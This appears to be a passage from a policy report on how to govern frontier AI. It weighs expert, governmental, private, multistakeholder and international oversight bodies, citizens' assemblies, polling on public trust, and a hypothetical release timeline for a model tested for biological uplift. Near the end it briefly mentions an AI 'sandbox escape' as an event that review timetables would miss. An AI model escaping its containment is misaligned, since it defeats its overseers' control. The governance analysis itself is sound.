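| **Multistakeholder body (ICANN)** | Its participants | Mainly companies that sell domain names | Its participants | An independent review panel or a court | People and companies its decisions harm, within limits |
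| **International agency (IAEA)** | Its board, with member states' approval | Member states | Member states | Its board; a country can also refuse to cooperate | Almost nobody, because it has legal immunity |

A body is easiest to capture or override when one party holds several of these powers. The president could appoint, dismiss and overrule the head of an AI office in the Commerce Department. A developer can choose, pay and replace an auditor under the White House commitment. In both cases, lawmakers could reduce that party's control by giving one of its powers to someone else, for example by letting CAISI assign auditors or letting a court decide whether an order against a model should continue.

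Drug companies' fees cover roughly two-thirds of the Food and Drug Administration's spending on reviewing human medicines. The companies negotiate the terms with the agency every five years, including targets for how quickly it should finish reviews. A levy on AI developers would give a regulator more money than Congress has offered CAISI, but it could also give the developers similar influence over it unless Congress set the rate and the deadlines without negotiating with them.

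Dividing power also has a drawback. If one body tests a model, another decides on its release and a third can reverse that decision, each can blame the others for a disaster. Roberts's objection to independent agencies applies here too, even if one rejects his reading of the Constitution. The law would have to name the person who makes the final decision and require that person to publish the reasons.

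## Whose consent a governing body needs

A law can name the person who makes the final decision on an AI model, but it can't by itself give everyone else a reason to accept that person's judgement. People who want experts to decide usually argue in three steps:

1. Some people know much more than others about what frontier models can do.
2. People who know more make better decisions.
3. So those people should decide which models companies may release.

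The first step is clearly true of hacking but less clearly true of loss of control, where even good testers disagree. The second step holds only if the experts want roughly what the public wants and the decision depends on what the experts know. For example, an engineer who can find every flaw in Fable's safeguards may not know how a hospital would manage without the model.

### Knowing better and being in charge

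The philosopher David Estlund thinks the argument fails even if its first two steps are true. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines a reply to the expert who claims a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation, but that doesn't entitle the surgeon to operate if the patient refuses.

Estlund's test is whether people could accept the grounds for a body's authority from any reasonable point of view. He argues that rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are. A group selected for its knowledge may also share biases that nobody has noticed. With AI, the experts' ties to developers are one obvious source of bias.

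He defends democracy partly because it tends to produce better decisions than chance would. He thinks a fair procedure isn't enough, because tossing a coin would also be fair. His theory would give little support to an elected government that ignored its own testers.

Jason Brennan, another philosopher, replies in *Against Democracy* (2016) that a patient who refuses an operation bears the consequences, whereas an ignorant electorate imposes its mistakes on everyone. He compares such an electorate to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. We would want a new trial, even if the court had selected the jury properly. Brennan agrees with Estlund that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, but he argues that incompetence can take that right away.

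If Lutnick relied on unchecked warnings in June, Brennan's principle would count against the Fable order even though an elected president's administration issued it.

Brennan suggests a council of knowledgeable citizens that could veto laws but not pass them. A similar council for AI could block a dangerous model while leaving approval to elected officials. This would limit the experts' power, though a veto still imposes their judgement on anyone who would have benefited from the model. Somebody also has to decide who is competent enough to sit on the council. The White House treated Collin Burns's time at Anthropic as a reason to remove him from CAISI, while a developer might see the same experience as his main qualification.

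### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A common compromise is to let experts settle the facts and let the public decide how much risk to accept. Similarly, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes ordinary citizens as well suited to judging what society values and how much risk it should bear, but says they should not be asked to diagnose an urgent technical incident.

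Suppose a model could help both hospitals and terrorists. Testers agree that releasing it would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, an average of 10 deaths a year. They also expect it to save 50 lives a year through better diagnosis. On average, release would save more lives than it took. But people may reasonably put extra weight on avoiding a catastrophe, or object that the patients who benefit aren't the people who would die in an attack. The testers know no more than anyone else about how to weigh these objections.

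The compromise works less well when the testers disagree. If their estimates of an attack run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the expected deaths run from 100 a year to one every ten years. Choosing which estimate to act on means deciding how cautious to be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid such value judgements, because they must decide how much evidence is enough. Testers who report that a model is "safe" make that judgement for the public. They would leave more of it to others if they reported the range of estimates and explained the disagreement.

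The public can't set a limit without the testers either. Someone who says no risk of an epidemic is acceptable may change their mind after learning that this limit would rule out every useful model in biology. The public and the testers have to consult each other repeatedly, which takes time.

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, presents the opposing case that urgent, technical decisions need expert leadership, citing Covid-19 lockdowns as an example of epidemiological expertise overriding public opinion. The example supports expert leadership less than it appears to, because epidemiologists could estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but ministers had to decide whether that was worth the lost education.

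Company executives currently make many of these judgements about AI. Sam Altman recently said "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman may be right about the trade-off, since most countries accept some road deaths for the sake of driving. But his knowledge of AI doesn't give him the authority to accept the risk for everyone else.

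### Landemore and Tang's assembly

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, would give some of that authority to ordinary people. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), published in the magazine Noema on 23 September, they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

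Eleven days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for AI to improve more slowly and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman made the same pledge within hours. Landemore and Tang don't think such promises will slow anyone down, because each company fears its rivals will keep going, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

They compare the problem to a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If every hunter stays in position, they catch a stag and eat for days. If one leaves to chase a hare, that hunter gets a small meal and the others go hungry. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will take the hare.

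Suppose a shared slowdown is worth *S* to a company, racing ahead is worth *H*, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. The company gains by slowing down only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do the same is greater than *H*/*S*. If *S* is 10 and *H* is 4, it needs to be more than 40% sure. If each of four rivals is 75% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 32%. If each is 90% likely, the chance rises to 66%.

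Better information could therefore produce a slowdown without a world government to enforce it. Landemore and Tang say the companies need verification and a witness they all believe. Evaluators could inspect the models, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators a company picked to apply limits it chose itself. The citizens' assembly would be the independent witness.

Their argument depends on every important player preferring a shared slowdown to winning. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Someone who believes that values winning (*H*) more than a shared slowdown (*S*), and no witness can make slowing down worthwhile for them.

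Members would be chosen by lot, as Landemore and Tang had already recommended with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Organisers of such assemblies usually invite a large random group, then choose among the volunteers so that the members match the population in age, sex, education and other characteristics. If seats in a global assembly of 1,000 were allocated by population, about 42 members would be American, although the United States has most of the computing power. This allocation would make the assembly more representative of humanity but less attractive to the US government.

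The assembly's independence would be hard to protect. A company shouldn't fund an assembly that judges it, but a government that funds it could use the money as leverage. A member who criticises a government's AI programme may also have to live under that government.

The mandate could be to judge whether developers are keeping to an agreed pace or to write principles for AI. Landemore describes the second job in an August essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce draft principles within months. People would then discuss and revise the draft online, in real time. Finally, national and local assemblies would feed into a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, which could ratify, amend or replace the text.

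Principles can take years to write, but a body acting as witness to a slowdown in AI development would have to be available whenever evaluators suspected a company of cheating. It would therefore need to be permanent, with staff and members who serve fixed terms.

Landemore accepts that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy. She answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. But that correction often took more than a century, although she recommends starting with chatbots because there may be little time.

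### What citizens' assemblies have achieved

France held one of the best-known citizens' assemblies in 2019 and 2020. Its organisers chose 150 people by lottery to reflect the country's mix of sex, age, education, social background, type of area and region. They asked the members how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way.

Over seven sessions, the members worked in five groups, heard from experts and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without a filter", but the government didn't implement most of them in their original form, according to Ter-Minassian. Its 2021 climate law weakened several of the main proposals.

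Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent online advertisements in 2024 had more direct results. Scammers were using AI to impersonate famous people, and the government didn't want to censor the internet. It sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do, then chose 447 people who were representative of the population. Tang says they deliberated in groups of ten, and a member had to convince the other nine before an idea could go further. They recommended making platforms liable for losses from such advertisements, and legislators later passed a law with support from several parties. Tang helped run the process and so has an interest in presenting it well, but the law is easy to verify.

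Snohomish County in Washington State asked 40 randomly selected residents how the local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they worked for more than 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. That is about 25 hours each, which is probably enough to decide when a county office should tell people it is using AI, but wouldn't be enough to judge whether a model could escape its developer's control.

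These cases are good evidence that ordinary people can handle a complicated subject if they have time and help. But the assemblies considered narrower questions than how fast AI should develop worldwide, and each worked within one country or county whose government could act on the results.

### Manipulation, complexity and enforcement

Whoever briefs an assembly can influence it. Some members of the French assembly felt experts were steering them, and activists lobbied members near the venue. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would study AI for three months, then choose among constitutions that others had drafted. Experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials. Those experts could sway the council by leaving out a danger, even if everything they taught was accurate. This risk would be smaller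 if critics wrote part of the material and all of it were published.

Using AI to collect people's views creates another opening for manipulation. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. A model summarising millions of comments could skew the result towards its own values without anybody intending it. Landemore suggests having several models debate one another, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but the same few companies would still control the models.

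Complexity is less of a problem if the assembly sets limits and leaves testers to measure whether models exceed them. It could decide, for example, that no model should give an amateur substantial help in making a virus, even if that limit delays medical research. It would have trouble deciding whether a particular model had exceeded that limit, and an assembly that meets over several months would be too slow to do so.

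Enforcement is the largest gap. Landemore compares the finished principles to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but which campaigners and governments cite against violators. She adds that a country that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or AI chips. But the United States largely controls the chips, and it is one of the two governments the assembly most needs to restrain.

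Some critics object to the whole approach. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too narrowly on random selection and deliberation. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, one of that paper's two co-authors prefers to think of politics in terms of "contentious publics". A union or a campaign group can keep pressing a government after it breaks a promise, but an assembly has usually disbanded by then. France's assembly might have got more of its proposals into law if an organised movement had backed it.

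Estlund's question also applies to citizens chosen by lot. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* says an assembly's legitimacy comes from being more representative than most elected bodies, but resembling the public doesn't give an assembly the public's permission to decide. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving such an assembly the final say would require everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they can't control. Within a country, a referendum or a parliamentary vote on the assembly's proposals would meet much of her objection, but nobody can hold either for the whole world.

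### People without a vote

Hassabis's Standards Body, Altman's international forum and the bills in Congress would all give Americans a leading role in controlling models that people use everywhere. Philosophers disagree about whether people in other countries would be wronged by this. Some think everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin (2007) shows in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that this principle could give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Other philosophers would include only the people who must obey a law.

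On the narrower view, an American body could control entry to the American market without foreigners' consent, because a company that dislikes the rules can stay out. Similarly, the EU can already fine OpenAI even though most of OpenAI's staff have no vote in Europe.

The harder cases involve effects in other countries. If an American regulator approves a model that helps someone start an epidemic, people in Kenya will bear a risk they had no part in accepting. They would have a stronger complaint about that approval than about a refusal, because an American company has no general duty to sell a model to Kenyans, but the United States has a duty not to expose them carelessly to a deadly virus. The French hospital that lost Fable is somewhere in between, because it had come to rely on a product that officials withdrew without warning.

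A treaty would let governments consent on their citizens' behalf. That consent means less where citizens can't choose their government, but it is better than none. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, argues that randomly chosen citizens should have a permanent role because the UN often works far from most people's daily lives. A small precedent is the first Global Assembly, which the group says ran alongside the 2021 UN climate conference with the UN secretary-general's endorsement. The assembly had no power over the governments negotiating there.

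Without a treaty, an American-led body could still publish its reasons, hear objections from abroad and let other countries set stricter rules for their own markets. It would then claim less authority over foreigners and need less consent from them, but it still couldn't claim that Kenyans had agreed to a release that endangered Kenya.

### Whom Americans trust

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults about this in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the country (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026).

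Respondents first rated, on a scale up to 10, how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". 78% chose 6 or higher, and 48% chose 10. They weren't told of any cost or delay, so oversight probably sounded more attractive than it would in a real proposal.

They then asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could choose one of seven answers, which appeared in random order:

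- a foreign government;
- a multinational partnership;
- a public-private partnership;
- private firms;
- the US government;
- no oversight necessary;
- none of the above.

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Of those who chose another option, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could just as easily mean that people distrusted everyone on the list. The survey had no separate "don't know" option, so both groups gave the same answer. People without an opinion may come to trust a new regulator once they hear about it, whereas people who distrust every institution may first need to see it act against a powerful company.

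The statistical analysis compares the odds of choosing each option with the odds of choosing "none". With other factors held constant, someone who rated oversight 10 had nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership as someone who rated it 5, but only about 60% of the odds of choosing private firms. The odds of choosing a public-private partnership hardly changed. If people had chosen "none" only from lack of interest, those who cared more about oversight might have been expected to choose both kinds of partnership over it more often. This is a hint that some people had other reasons for choosing "none", but it isn't conclusive, because concern about oversight may also have changed which institutions people liked.

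Rivalry with China also affected the answers. On similar ten-point scales, 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. Respondents who rated that concern at 10 had roughly double the odds of choosing the US government over "none" compared with those who rated it at 5, but the concern had no clear effect on support for a multinational partnership.

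Income also mattered. People in households earning at least $100,000 had about three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none" as those in households earning under $25,000. A body that appeals mainly to richer Americans may struggle to claim the consent of the rest.

The survey is weaker evidence about regulators than its title suggests, because it asked who should "manage and operate" AI. Someone might trust OpenAI to run a model and still want the government to inspect it, just as airlines fly planes that the FAA certifies. "Multinational partnership" is also ambiguous, since a respondent could have imagined a treaty between governments or a joint venture between large companies. The survey took place more than a year before the order against Fable, which may have changed how people see the US government's role.

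### What the 2026 polls asked

Polls of Americans about AI have since become common. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026, all of which asked about the speed of AI.

| Poll | What it asked | Main result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fox News**, 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US "moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace"? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
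| **CBS News/YouGov**, 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should US companies "do with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 55% stop or slow down | 68% | 41% |
| **Quinnipiac**, 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down | Not published | Not published |
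| **AP-NORC**, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| **The Economist/YouGov**, 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

The wording of poll questions seems to matter a great deal. Support for stopping or slowing down was 22 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll than in CBS's a week earlier. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and presented the pause as a way to evaluate their safety, while CBS asked only about speed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop completely, compared with 12% in CBS's. Different sampling methods may explain some of the gap, but many people apparently find a pause more acceptable when it has a purpose and an end.

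None of the five included a question about who should order the pause. A Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites came a little closer, finding that 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted to pause AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. But the 57% could include supporters of FRONTIER's veto, MONITOR's licences or something much weaker. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls only broadly indicate how people would judge particular proposals.

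British surveys have asked more directly about institutions, though they are older. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research organisations, surveyed about 4,000 people in late 2022 and early 2023. Asked who should be most responsible for making sure AI is used safely, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer. In a survey published in 2025, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

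Americans might give similar answers if a poll included an independent regulator among the options, which RAND's did not. But they might trust such a regulator less than Britons do, particularly now that the president can dismiss the heads of most American regulators.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

Even a perfect poll would measure only perceived legitimacy. A regulator could be popular because it had hidden its mistakes, and would lose that support if people learned of them. A court could become unpopular by ordering officials to lift a ban on a model that frightened people, but that wouldn't make its decision illegitimate if the officials had no evidence for the ban.

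Popularity still matters in practice. A body that most people distrust will have trouble getting money from Congress or surviving a change of government, and companies will defy it more easily. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but that right was almost useless once the staff refused to accept their decision.

Consent requires more than popularity, because people must be able to refuse. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to a government merely by staying in the country. He wrote that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. People exposed to an engineered virus or a cyberattack on their hospital have even less chance to leave. No governing body can get each person's consent to such risks. A body that bans frontier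 models also lacks everyone's consent, since the people who would have benefited from the models never agreed to the ban.

Estlund's standard is more realistic because it requires that people have good reason to accept a body's authority, and a body can give them such reasons. It can let them help set the limits on risk, show them the evidence behind a decision and give them somewhere to challenge it. Anthropic's users got none of these under the Fable order, and a private standards body could fail in the same way even if all its experts were right.

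## One release decision under each design, and how designs combine

In this invented case the evidence is deliberately unclear, since that makes good reasons hardest to give. A developer called Halden submits a model, Heron, for testing on day 0 and plans to release it on day 30. Testers recruit 40 volunteers who have studied some biology but never worked with viruses, and ask each to write a workable laboratory plan for growing a harmless virus. Half can use Heron and half can use only the internet. Nine of the 20 with Heron succeed, compared with 4 of the 20 without it.

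Two qualified teams study the results and report on day 20. The first concludes that Heron more than doubles an amateur's chance of success, and wants to keep it from the public. The second replies that even if Heron made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in Heron's favour about once in eleven trials. It adds that having a written plan is not the same as having a virus, and recommends release with safeguards.

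Neither team has made a mistake. The Institute for Security and Technology lists biological capability among the dangers with no agreed evaluation method.

### Five ways to decide

Under the compulsory version of Hassabis's Standards Body, its staff and any federal agency that helped with the biological tests would see the full results. The staff could decide by day 30, because one organisation would both test and judge. Hassabis describes no appeals process. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would let a developer appeal to the body's board, then to a supervising agency and finally to a federal court. Before that, a contested finding would go through a settlement process meant to fix problems rather than punish the developer. The most likely failure is therefore a quiet compromise in which Halden promises stronger safeguards and launches on time. The public might never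 learn that one team had wanted to stop the launch.

A government regulator with licensing powers would give both reports to the Commerce Secretary, who would decide by day 30 if the law set that deadline. Halden could appeal to a court. Because the reports disagree, political interference would be easier, since a secretary could choose the one the president preferred and still cite respected scientists. ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings.

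Under private inspection, as set out in the July text of the FRONTIER Act published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Halden's licensed inspector could hire specialists for part of the work but would remain responsible for the conclusion. If the inspector agreed with the first team on day 20 and judged the danger imminent, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary by day 23, in time to stop the launch.

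If the inspector saw a serious but not imminent problem, it could recommend changes in a supplemental report. Halden would have until day 27 to answer, and the inspector would then have another week to judge the answer. Halden would not have to send both documents to the Commerce Department until day 41, 11 days after Heron went on sale. Halden would be paying the inspector, and if a catastrophe followed, the bill would let victims win damages from the inspector only if they could prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". The inspector would therefore have little to lose by deciding that the danger wasn't imminent.

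On a multistakeholder board, most members could see only a summary of the biological results, because circulating the full results would be dangerous. The board could vote by day 30, but if it were divided, it might not reach the required majority. A participant who objected could go to an independent review panel, as at ICANN.

An international agency modelled on the civil aviation body would leave the decision to Halden's government and check whether the national regulator had followed an agreed method. It would see only what that government shared. Conner leaves open whether the unpublished American testing framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Even with full access, the agency might act too late. After the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council took ten months to impose sanctions.

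| Design | Who sees the full evidence? | Who decides? | By which day? | Who can appeal? | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert body** | Its staff, the developer and some federal agencies | Its staff, then its board if the developer objects | 30 | The developer, to the board, the supervising agency and a court | A compromise that hides the disagreement |
| **Government regulator** | Public testers and the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary | 30, if the law sets a deadline | The developer, to a court | The Secretary picks the report the president prefers |
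| **Licensed private inspector** | The inspector, the developer and, on request, the Commerce Department | The developer, unless the Secretary intervenes | 23 for an urgent referral; up to 41 for other problems | The developer, at a hearing and then in court | The inspector decides that the danger isn't imminent |
| **Multistakeholder body** | A few members with security clearance | The board | 30 for a vote, perhaps without a result | Any participant, to a review panel | Deadlock |
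| **International agency** | The home government, and the agency if that government agrees | The home country's regulator | 30 for the regulator; months for the agency | Other governments, through the agency's board | The home government withholds the evidence |

### How voting rules shift power

Suppose the multistakeholder board has 15 members, five of them from industry, and needs a two-thirds majority of 10 votes to act. Any six members can then block a decision. Who benefits depends on what happens when the board reaches no decision.

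If Heron can be sold unless the board restricts it, the five industry members need only one ally to block a restriction. If it needs the board's approval first, six cautious members can block its release. If the industry members and two others favour release and the other eight oppose it, neither side has the 10 votes it needs, so Heron goes on sale under the first rule and stays off the market under the second. The two rules give different results whenever six to nine members favour release.

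The choice of default can have a very large effect. Suppose the industry members always vote for release and each of the other ten is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. With release as the default, the board would stop a model only if all ten voted against release, which would happen about 0.1% of the time. If release needed approval, the board would stop a model about 38% of the time. Under a simple majority, it would stop a model about 5% of the time with either default, because 15 votes can't tie. Real members would hear the same evidence and tend to vote together, which would narrow the gap.

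A majority of independent members gives less protection than it seems to. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas. If all 10 industry governors on such a board voted against a restriction, it would pass only if all 12 public governors supported it.

Industry can also gain influence when the independent governors are chosen. Thomas wants each independent candidate to win a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the independent ones, so that companies respect the people who judge them. With five industry seats, three industry governors could then reject every candidate they thought too strict. Thomas would also let the supervising agency veto candidates, which would keep out those who obviously favored the industry but wouldn't bring back critics the industry governors had rejected.

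A third option is to make a limited release the default. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes releasing frontier models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, and putting a time limit on every decision to block or release. Heron could similarly go to vetted vaccine laboratories while testing continued. Under that default, Halden would lose sales and the cautious members would have to accept some risk, so both would have a reason to keep negotiating.

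### The remaining design choices

Anyone who drafted a law for such a body would have seven more things to settle.

- **Mandate.** The law has to define which models and dangers the body covers. Senator Ted Cruz described his negotiations over a Senate bill as concerning biological or nuclear threats, Stan reports. A law confined to those would cover Heron but not the hacking that led to the Fable order. Thomas would start with models trained on at least 10²⁶ operations and let the supervising agency change the threshold, because existing members of an industry body could set it to suit themselves.
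- **Funding.** Thomas suggests $1 million a year as a benchmark for what a good AI engineer costs. At that price, CAISI's whole budget would pay for ten. He would charge companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share.
- **Guaranteed access.** FRONTIER's July text gives inspectors a right to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. If a developer limits that access in any important way, the inspector has to describe the limit in its report.
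- **Secrecy.** Testers can't publish a recipe for a virus, but secrecy also hides their mistakes. Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to let federally funded research centres check the classified cyber tests that President Trump ordered in June, because no qualified outsider is now in a position to catch errors.
- **Sanctions.** A penalty has to cost more than the developer gains by ignoring the rules. FRONTIER would fine the largest developers up to $1 million a day for each breach of their inspection duties. A company in that group has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $9 million a day.
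- **Appeal.** FRONTIER would give a developer a hearing if the government stopped its model. A law could also let a hospital or a state challenge a decision to release one. Employees need a way to report trouble too. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. That is slightly too harsh, since any member of the public could confidentially report a safety incident, but an employee who saw a broken rule and no incident would have nowhere obvious to go.
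- **Expiry date.** *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that early choices about governing a technology can be hard to undo later. A law that lapsed after five years would make Congress reconsider a bad design, though a divided Congress might let a good one lapse as well.

### Three functions with different funders

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote about several of these choices for the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent. They think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but only if it separates three functions from the start.

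| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety specifications**, which define "safe" and "tested" | A body free of industry money | Neutral funders outside the industry |
| **Testing infrastructure**, the shared tools that make results comparable | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks | AI companies |
| **Evaluation** of particular models | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group | Not settled separately; the companies would make multi-year commitments of money and access |

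Splitting the money in this way would prevent a subtle kind of influence. A company that pays for a testing laboratory can make the tests faster and cheaper, but if it also pays the people who set the passing standard, it can make the tests easier to pass.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy list five unresolved questions about a FINRA for AI: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Their plan answers the question of independence best, at least for the people who write the specifications, but they don't identify the neutral funders. The specifications would depend on politicians if Congress paid for them, or on a foundation's priorities if a foundation did.

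The plan would use one agreement to cover both the companies' funding and access to their models, including models they use only internally, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. This would help with companies that signed, but only a law could bind one that refused. Scholarships and secure careers would ease the shortage of evaluators, but not within a year or two.

The plan partly answers the questions about national security and legitimacy. It calls for publishing ratings, giving confidential findings to the developer and classifying details of dangerous capabilities. A small intelligence team with security clearance could tell the testers about threats but couldn't write the tests. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats, though the plan doesn't specify how many or what they could vote on. As with the 15-member board, two or three seats could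 matter a great deal or very little, depending on the voting rule.

The proposal acknowledges that it doesn't solve the measurement problem. It would attach only "provisional confidence" to early evaluations and certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. With shared tools, Heron's two teams would know that their equipment hadn't caused their disagreement. They would still disagree about whether a written plan is good evidence of a real danger, and the proposal names nobody to decide between them.

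### A combined design

The missing decision could go to a public official, who in the combined design below would be the under secretary of commerce responsible for AI. Independent experts test the model, the under secretary decides, a court reviews the decision, and other countries can inspect the method. A separate board, like the international accounting board, would write the test standards independently of both companies and the president. This design would need a statute.

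| Day | What happens to Heron |
|---|---|
| **0** | Halden submits the model. The authority chooses two teams and pays them from a levy on computing power. |
| **20** | Both teams report to Halden and the authority at the same time. |
| **23** | The teams publish a joint summary without dangerous details. It explains where they disagree and what further test might settle it. |
| **30** | The under secretary allows a full release, limits it to vetted users or holds it for up to 45 days, and publishes the reasons. If the under secretary misses the deadline, only vetted users get the model, for the same 45 days. |
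| **40** | A federal court rules on any challenge. |
| **75** | The restriction ends unless the under secretary presents new evidence and the court agrees to extend it. |

Because the evidence was divided, the under secretary would probably let vaccine laboratories use Heron while the teams repeated the trial with 200 volunteers. If the success rates stayed at 45% and 20%, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials, and the second team would have to drop its statistical objection. It could still argue that being able to write a plan doesn't show that someone could make the virus. The under secretary would then have to decide how much uncertainty the public should accept, which is a better use of political authority than guessing at the result of a small trial.

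The judges would ask whether the under secretary had followed the published method and had reasonable grounds for the decision, so they wouldn't need to be experts in virology. The ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* similarly pairs a government emergency power with prompt judicial review. Requiring the court's consent to an extension would also guard against endless renewals.

Foreign testing institutes would receive the test instructions, anonymised scores and the under secretary's reasons, but not Heron's weights or any dangerous biological details. They could repeat the harmless trial on models from their own countries and publish criticisms. This would add no time to the American decision. It might also prepare for an arrangement in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises the others' approvals, which Thomas, following Google, sees as the lasting answer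 to foreign models. Governments are unlikely to recognise an approval if they can't see how the testers reached it.

An undisputed model would wait 30 days, about as long as under Hassabis's plan. A disputed one could wait 75 days, or 165 with a single 90-day extension. A model held that long might be out of date before the public could use it. The delay would also harm patients who would have benefited from faster research. The wait would be easiest to justify for dangers like Heron's, where a mistaken release could kill many people.

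The design is weakest against a president who wants a dangerous model released, because the president could dismiss an under secretary who refused to allow it. A developer will ask a court to lift an unjustified restriction, but nobody has as strong an incentive to challenge an unjustified release. Congress could let state attorneys general sue over such a release, although judges might hesitate to order a federal official to restrict a model. The published summary would at least show voters that one team had warned against release.

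The timetable also starts when a developer submits a model for release, so it would not have covered OpenAI's sandbox escape. Congress could start it before the developer first used the model internally, as SAFE AI would, but the authority would then have many more models to test. The design also would not stop a foreign developer from posting an equally dangerous model online. FRONTIER's July text would partly address copies by extending an emergency order to modified versions of a restricted model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. The order would be hard to enforce against an anonymous programmer abroad.

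Finally, the authority would have to be good at its job. The July text of FRONTIER, the existing bill closest to this design, creates the under secretary in a single line of the definitions section, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that official would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including those for licensing inspectors. By comparison, OSHA's quickest standard took 15 months.
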